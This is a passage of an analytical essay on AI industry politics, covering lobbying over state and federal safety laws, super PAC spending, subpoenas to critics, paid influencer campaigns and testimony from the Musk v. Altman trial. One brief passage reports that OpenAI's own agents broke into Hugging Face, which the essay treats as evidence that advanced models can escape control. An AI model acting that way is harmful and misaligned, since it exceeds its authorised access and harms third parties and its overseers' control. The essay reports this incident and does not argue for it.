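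Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws with federal law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this (94%) is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster use of AI. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the trade group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of safety rules for frontier developers.

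At the panel where Schruers spoke, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress could identify the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. A company that objected only to inconsistency between state laws should accept this. If it would support only a weak national standard, its real objection would be to the protections themselves.

SB 1047 and its successors exempted nearly all small companies, so the simple argument that these laws would burden them directly fails. Andreessen Horowitz also made a better argument, which is that start-ups build their products on larger companies' models. If a court shut down a model, or a developer stopped releasing open models for fear of lawsuits, start-ups that had never trained a large model could lose one they depended on. This argument applies mainly to liability and shutdown rules, and is a poor reason to oppose publishing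 a safety framework.

Meta also had a better reason than OpenAI to oppose SB 1047, because it releases open models. Brookings notes that people have removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If courts decided that openly releasing a dangerous model was careless, a company that gave its models away would face more legal risk than one that kept them on its own servers. Meta's opposition could therefore reflect its business model. But the ease of removing safeguards is also a reason to regulate open models, since whoever downloads one can make it more dangerous.

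The competition argument is strongest when the rivals are foreign. Lehane wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. If he is right, an American company bound by such a law is in the worst position in the two-firm game, taking care while its rival rushes. A government can require foreign companies to obey its rules if they want to sell there, as the European law does, but this wouldn't stop a Chinese company from developing a dangerous model at home.

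However, the argument doesn't support OpenAI's preference for federal over state regulation, because neither a federal nor a state safety law would bind a Chinese laboratory in China. But unlike California, the federal government can negotiate treaties and restrict chip exports, so the argument supports diplomacy alongside domestic rules. It is a weak argument against disclosure duties that don't slow companies down.

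### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's support for regulation has also led to accusations of bad faith. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to obtain rules that hurt its competitors.

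Amodei replied in a public statement in October 2025. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. Anthropic's record mostly supports him. It had asked California to weaken SB 1047's enforcement, whereas a company that wanted to keep newcomers out would have wanted expensive requirements and a low threshold for coverage.

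Sacks's charge is more plausible if it concerns companies that are already large. If a safety law cost every company it covers $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Anthropic also had a safety framework before it supported laws requiring one, and it noted in 2024 that some competitors had none. Such a law would cost those competitors more than it cost Anthropic.

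But a company trapped by competition would want the same law, because it would already be paying for precautions its rivals had skipped. To prove regulatory capture, Sacks would also have to show that the law harms the public.

### Why did OpenAI ask for regulation?

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before it adjourned and require testing, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

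| Date | OpenAI on state safety laws | OpenAI on federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | Wants Washington to lead, and cites voluntary commitments as progress |
| August 2025 | Wants California to accept European or federal agreements instead of its own rules | Wants federal agencies to do the most advanced testing |
| July 2026 | Accepts disclosure, incident reports and audits, but warns of "policy creep" | Wants clear requirements for frontier developers |
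| September 2026 | Endorses four more California bills | Wants mandatory rules before Congress adjourns |

Lehane wrote that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four California bills, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do. He was less candid about SB 53. He listed it among the laws OpenAI had supported, but didn't mention that the company had lobbied against it.

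OpenAI's incentives had changed too. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also begun to pay for better safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during development and adopt stronger security. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, but might also be necessary.

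Much of the change came before the incidents, so they can't explain all of it. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on the state laws. On July 15, Lehane (2026) accepted independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack five days later, according to its technical report on the attack.

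State laws are a better explanation for the earlier shift. By July, California and New York had enacted safety laws and Illinois had advanced one. OpenAI would have to comply with state requirements anyway, so a similar federal law would add little to its compliance costs and might replace several sets of rules with one. If this explanation is right, the states helped create industry support for federal regulation by legislating while companies were still telling them to wait for federal rules.

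OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 fits a wish to displace state laws better than its conduct in September 2026 does. In July 2026, Lehane still warned of "chaos at the state level". In September he wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted, and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". OpenAI would probably not have asked California for more regulation if its main aim had been to escape state regulation.

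However, OpenAI conceded less with these endorsements than it might appear. The legislature had already passed all four bills when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed two that same day. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains what each bill does. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent assessors but doesn't require developers to hire them, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots, would directly regulate a product like OpenAI's.

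New incentives therefore explain much of the change, and they may have changed beliefs too. OpenAI's own agents carried out an attack, which gave the company both a reason to fear liability and direct evidence that advanced models can escape control. Its reaction to a specific federal bill will be more revealing, especially if the bill leaves stricter state laws in place.

### The White House accord

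In early September 2026, OpenAI said that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Three weeks later, on September 29, it signed the voluntary White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, NDTV Profit reported. The companies promised safety controls, audits and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

The accord includes most of the largest American developers, which should appeal to a company trapped by competition. But such a company would want enforcement, because otherwise a rival could sign and then cut corners. A company trying to avoid legislation would prefer the accord as it is, without enforcement. All six companies had reason to sign, including Meta, which had refused to sign Europe's code, so we can't infer much about their motives from their signatures.

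In earlier letters, OpenAI used voluntary agreements to argue against state regulation. In 2024 it cited its commitments to the Biden White House while asking California not to regulate frontier models, and in 2025 it proposed that a federal agreement should count as compliance with state law. A signatory of the 2026 accord that made the same argument against a binding audit requirement would be using its safety promise to avoid a safety law. A signatory caught in a competitive trap would instead be expected to ask Congress to make the accord's audits mandatory for everyone.

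## What do election spending and pressure on critics show?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord for the company. The year before, he and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Super PACs are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They must report their donors and election spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so we can see who paid for this opposition more clearly than with most lobbying.

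### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the group in August 2025. The firm and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have given it $50 million, according to FEC records that Reuters cites. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity among the other backers. The group says it wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

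The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The larger figure covers the whole network, including Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Announcing a large total helps a group that wants candidates to fear it, even if the group never spends the money.

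Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake rewarded friends and punished critics in both parties, using advertisements about whatever voters cared about. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and the candidates it backed won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency. Josh Vlasto, one of the two strategists who run Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake.

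The new group's first advertisements followed the same method. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent nearly $750,000 promoting Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. One of these advertisements mentioned American technology investment but never directly mentioned AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The group may have avoided the subject because its position was unpopular. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed down. But avoiding the subject doesn't show that the group was insincere, because campaigners who sincerely hold unpopular opinions also prefer to talk about other things.

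### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he wasn't close to being the front-runner, and the attack boosted his campaign.

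The group's Democratic arm, Think Big, attacked Bores over immigration. He had once worked for Palantir, a software company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Think Big urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". In a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Bores said the claims were false because he had left Palantir over its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, co-founded Palantir.

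If Bores is right, Think Big misled voters about him, which is different from misleading them about a safety measure. The group didn't hide why it opposed him. Bores himself said it had been "so transparent" about its fear that he would regulate AI.

Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

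Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June. We can't tell whether opposition spending caused his loss, since his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The group therefore failed if it wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of that seat.

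Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to warn other politicians. Sacha Haworth, director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, thinks it aimed to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying out of AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A successful warning would be hard to detect because its main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced.

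The timing also suggests that the group cared about more than the text of the RAISE Act. When it targeted Bores, the bill was still in its stricter form, which a sincere opponent could have objected to. The state weakened the bill in December. Think Big had spent only $1.1 million against Bores by February, so about $7 million of the spending came after the change. Leading the Future even endorsed the RAISE Act around the time of the primary, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

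A group that objected only to the original bill would have had little reason to keep attacking the bill's sponsor. The attacks make more sense if the group wanted to punish him as a warning to others or expected him to seek tougher rules in Congress. Even if it expected that, it could have sincerely believed that tougher rules would do harm.

### Meta, Anthropic and the other side's money

Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company planned to put $45 million into one, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million into another for California. Gold writes that the American Technology Excellence Project aims partly to counter state regulation of AI. By 2025 the states were passing safety laws while Congress was not, so a company that wanted to prevent such laws would naturally spend its money on state elections.

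Anthropic funded the opposing campaign. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First Action, the advocacy arm of Public First, and by October it had given at least $40 million, Reuters reports. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred its money from going toward elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction has limited effect, because when Anthropic's money covers a nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

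| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | One national framework instead of state laws |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | The same |
| Meta | Two super PACs for state elections | $65 million planned | Lighter state regulation of AI |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | Stricter rules, with no federal law overriding the states |

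Other donors followed. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI, had spent $48 million by mid-October. Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million. The cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he gave because he feared a "ruthless political entity" would silence politicians. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his own group.

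This escalation resembles the race between AI companies. Once one side has a large fund for attacking candidates, the other side needs one too, even if both would prefer that neither had it. But competition doesn't explain why Leading the Future started first. It also explains an investor's opposition less easily than a developer's. A rule on one developer would put that company at a disadvantage to its rivals, but Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies, so a rule that slowed them all equally wouldn't disadvantage it in the same way. The firm could still lose money if the rule made the whole industry less profitable.

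### Who won the midterms?

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million, using a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. By either measure, AI money was a small part of election spending. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

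Leading the Future, on the industry's side, had a higher win rate than Public First, but it had put most of its general election money into safe seats. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed (85%), with two races still undecided, and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed (59%). Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a strongly Republican state. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts both industries together, reports that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result.

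Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First had supported both. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

AI was only one of the reasons for the result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Much of the hostility to AI concerned data centres and jobs, so voting against an industry candidate didn't necessarily mean supporting safety testing.

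Leading the Future's choice of candidates doesn't suggest that it wanted to defeat every safety measure. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation. The group may tolerate some regulation, or it may want access to whoever wins. Access would be particularly useful for stopping a bill, because opponents need to block it in only one house of Congress. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

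### Was Brockman's donation personal?

OpenAI's public position and its president's donation appeared to conflict most sharply in September and October 2026. Lehane had called for mandatory national safety rules on the company's behalf, while Leading the Future was spending Brockman's money on candidates who opposed "heavy-handed" regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

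OpenAI says the donation was personal. In June it wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". The FEC records that Gizmodo cites support part of the claim, since they list the Brockmans as the donors, at $12.5 million each. The couple gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so their large political donations extended well beyond AI policy.

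But OpenAI and the group were less separate than the company's statement suggested. Transformer reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy also believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

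OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted when the group was starting but has no current role. Leamer might have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, which would make his message consistent with the denials about money. That shorthand would still suggest that at least one person in the network saw little difference between the company and its president.

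Brockman's donation and OpenAI's call for regulation can also be consistent. A person can want one federal safety law and oppose separate state laws, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". He also gave the money in 2025, when OpenAI was still resisting California's SB 53, so the donation fits the company's position at the time better than its position a year later. The attack on Bores is harder to explain this way. OpenAI now supports the RAISE Act as a model for federal law, and its president's money helped to defeat Bores, who sponsored the act.

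Brockman later decided not to give the group a second $25 million. He told staff that it had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages about the pressure on him. Employees warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026).

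He stopped giving because of the trouble it caused, which shows that incentives can work against resistance. It doesn't show that he had changed his mind about regulation. AI companies compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety. Because these researchers could leave for a rival, they had influence over how their own president spent his money. Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again.

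### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had put pressure on critics more directly in 2025. Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised the company. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received one. They included Encode, which had worked on SB 53; The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies; the Future of Life Institute; the San Francisco Foundation; and the campaign group Ekō.

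Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said the company asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom his group had discussed the restructuring.

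Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owns a rival AI company. These questions were legitimate, at least for organisations that had intervened in the case or received money from Musk, as the Future of Life Institute had. Calvin and Johnston said Musk didn't fund their groups.

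Kwon's explanation fits the questions about money better than the questions about legislation. OpenAI needed Encode's funding records and correspondence with Musk to find out whether he was paying the group, but it didn't need everything Encode's general counsel had written about a state bill. The breadth of the demands makes intimidation, or at least a wish to learn about critics' plans, more plausible. But lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, and nobody has published an order from OpenAI's leaders to intimidate nonprofits.

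Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He warned that OpenAI shouldn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His reaction suggests that not every employee considered the subpoenas normal or necessary. Demanding a critic's messages also gives a company no direct advantage in building AI, so the company can't excuse it by pointing to the race between developers.

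### Hidden sponsors

The best-supported allegations of covert campaigning concern Build American AI. WIRED found that the nonprofit was paying social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says WIRED also found that influencers labelled some posts as advertisements without making clear who had paid for them. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video and that OpenAI denied funding or supporting the nonprofit.

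After the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed a set of anonymous accounts on X, the nonprofit Build American AI acknowledged that one of its outside vendors was behind them, Transformer reports. The admission came days after OpenAI's June statement condemned tactics that hide who is behind a political message. We don't know whether Brockman, Andreessen or the other donors knew about the accounts.

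The evidence for a later allegation is weaker. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* claims that more than 80 influencers were "likely" paid to share articles defending chip sales and attacking "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most didn't mention a sponsor. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, has campaigned against some of the people involved. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) treats the campaign as an allegation, and nobody has proved that Nvidia paid for it.

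Leading the Future has also made its spending hard to follow by routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that this hides which consultants and advertisers the group pays. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint.

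Secrecy is only weak evidence of bad faith here, because the side that favours regulation also channels some of its money through a nonprofit. The anonymous accounts are stronger evidence, since whoever ran them wanted the public to mistake a paid campaign for ordinary opinion. But people who sincerely believe in a cause sometimes deceive others to advance it, so the accounts don't show whether the people paying for them thought AI was dangerous.

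### Do the donors believe what they say?

The donations, the attack on Bores and the paid influencers clearly show that the opposition was organised and deliberate. Whether the donors also meant to undermine safety depends mainly on what they believed about the rules.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that fear of AI deciding to kill people was a "category error", because AI isn't alive and has no wishes of its own. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". Someone who believes this would oppose even a safety rule that cost companies little and applied to all of them, if they expected it to lead to stricter rules.

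He published both essays about two years before Leading the Future existed, and they made him a target for critics, so he probably didn't invent his views to justify the super PAC. But he had already been investing in technology companies for over a decade, so the essays don't show that he held those views before he had money at stake. In the first essay, he described supporters of AI regulation using a borrowed distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely want a regulation, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. Opponents of regulation can also be both sincere and self-interested.

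The strongest evidence against Andreessen's good faith is his firm's false claims about SB 1047. The firm may have been deliberately deceptive, but its claims don't show that Andreessen secretly shares the fears he ridicules, and his essays make that unlikely.

Leading the Future's own statements are less informative. Hunt told Reuters that the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", which nearly any opponent of state laws could say. The group could show that it is sincere by backing a specific federal bill with mandatory audits, particularly one OpenAI already supports. It did endorse the RAISE Act in 2026, and Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, though only after the legislature had passed it. Transformer suggests that the network's shift followed OpenAI's, while Andreessen Horowitz continued to resist state laws.

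Brockman can't use Andreessen's defence as easily, because his company, OpenAI, says publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. His donation could reflect a sincere belief that state laws are the wrong remedy, a wish to protect OpenAI's business, or both. The donors to Leading the Future may therefore have different motives, and proof that one of them acted in bad faith wouldn't show that the others did.

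## What have internal documents and insiders revealed?

Brockman's 2017 notes reveal more of his private thinking than his political donations do. They are public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and produced the fullest public record yet of private deliberation at an AI company. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's leaders had wrongly turned a charity into a business. Most of the documents are therefore about money and control, but some of the testimony was about safety measures.

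### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left in 2018 and sued in 2024. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of having "stole[n] a charity" when they added a for-profit arm. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), his lawyer also told jurors that the two had not prioritised safety as OpenAI's founding charter required. OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, had discussed creating a for-profit himself, and was suing to help his own company, xAI.

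Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims. The Next Web's *Brockman’s diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it* explains that the remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, depended more on outcomes than on intent. The jury therefore no longer had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had meant to mislead anyone.

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders were honest.

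### Founding emails and Brockman's journal

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is the reasoning of a competitive trap, and Altman used it before OpenAI had any investors to satisfy. He also wrote that their laboratory would aggressively support regulation, a promise that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's lobbying against California's safety bills in 2024 and 2025.

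Later emails are mostly about money. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk supported a for-profit and insisted that OpenAI needed "billions" to be relevant compared with Google. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes from a September 2017 call that record him planning to move to a B-corp (a business with a stated public purpose) or an ordinary corporation. He wanted to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The talks failed because the other founders refused to give him full control.

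Musk then wanted Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for some time. Brockman considered this demand in his journal on November 6, 2017. The table shows three passages from that day and a separate 2017 entry about Brockman's wealth, along with how each side reads them.

| What Brockman wrote | Musk's reading | The defence's reading |
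|---|---|---|
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | He knew the commitment to the nonprofit was false | He was explaining why he shouldn't make the commitment, and he never accepted Musk's terms |
| "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | He admitted hiding plans for a for-profit | Accepting the terms and then creating a for-profit would have been deceptive, so he refused them |
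| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He knew that converting it without Musk was wrong | He and Sutskever acted on this scruple by keeping Musk on the board and trying to fund the nonprofit |
| "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | He wanted to get rich | Musk's lawyers took private reflections out of context |

The context supports OpenAI's reading of the first passage. Brockman had just written that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", so he was describing a lie he wanted to avoid telling. The Next Web printed a version in which he can't believe "that we committed", which makes him seem to admit a lie he had already told.

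OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because Altman and Brockman also gave assurances outside the journal. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers cited statements from late 2017 and early 2018 in which both men expressed support for the nonprofit structure. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding only whether Musk had enough evidence for a trial, so she did not find that Brockman had deceived him.

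OpenAI's Greg Brockman agreed in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and said "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). His stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money. Brockman's journal partly supports him. Brockman doubted that a nonprofit could raise billions, but he also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't yet make it move faster. The need for money was real but not yet urgent, and the for-profit that would meet it would also make the founders rich. The documents can't show which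 consideration mattered more.

These passages are about corporate form, not safety tests or safety laws. Corporate form affects safety indirectly, because a nonprofit board can put its mission ahead of profit. In the September call, Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary corporation because it wouldn't be "beholden" to the mission, which he described as reducing existential risk. But a founder could want a for-profit and still want careful testing, so evidence that Brockman wanted one is of little use in predicting how he would treat a safety measure.

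### What witnesses said about safety

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to deliberate undermining. She said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel at the time, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

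If Altman knew that the lawyers had made no such decision, he misled a colleague to get around a safety measure, which would be deliberate undermining. But he may have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati's testimony doesn't establish what he believed. Her testimony does fit her wider complaint that he told different people opposite things, reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Ortutay and O'Brien's (2026) *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* reports that Altman described himself that way when he testified. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she had no obvious reason to want Musk to win.

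Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described neglect of safety at the company. She testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products, and that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. The release is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders wanted, but it shows that the board couldn't stop a powerful partner from skipping its review.

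Campbell left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team, which might have biased her account. But she conceded under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. That answer hurt the side that had called her, which makes her more believable.

Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reports that Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said the board hadn't been confident that it was properly informed. The board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him in less than a week, after pressure from employees and investors. McCauley lost her seat as a result and may resent it, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on her account. The directors had the legal power to put the mission first, but employees and investors made that power very hard to use.

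The Musk-OpenAI trial revealed little about the dangers of AI because the judge ruled that existential risk was outside its scope. However, The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the jury that competition to build AGI could be a risk in its own right. Russell was describing the structural explanation, although Musk's lawsuit alleged a betrayal.

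### The departures of 2024

Campbell's team was the second safety group that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. The first, the Superalignment team, had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023.

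Leike said that OpenAI neglected safety work because it cared more about products. He did not claim that its leaders wanted the work to fail. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so he had a stake in how the two companies compared. But anyone could check that OpenAI had made the promise and that the team no longer existed.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and had information about the risks of their systems that they weren't obliged to share. The signatories asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public when other channels failed.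 They blamed structural incentives and did not accuse any named executive of hiding a danger. Their proposals were also a test of good faith, because a company could accept them without delaying a model.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

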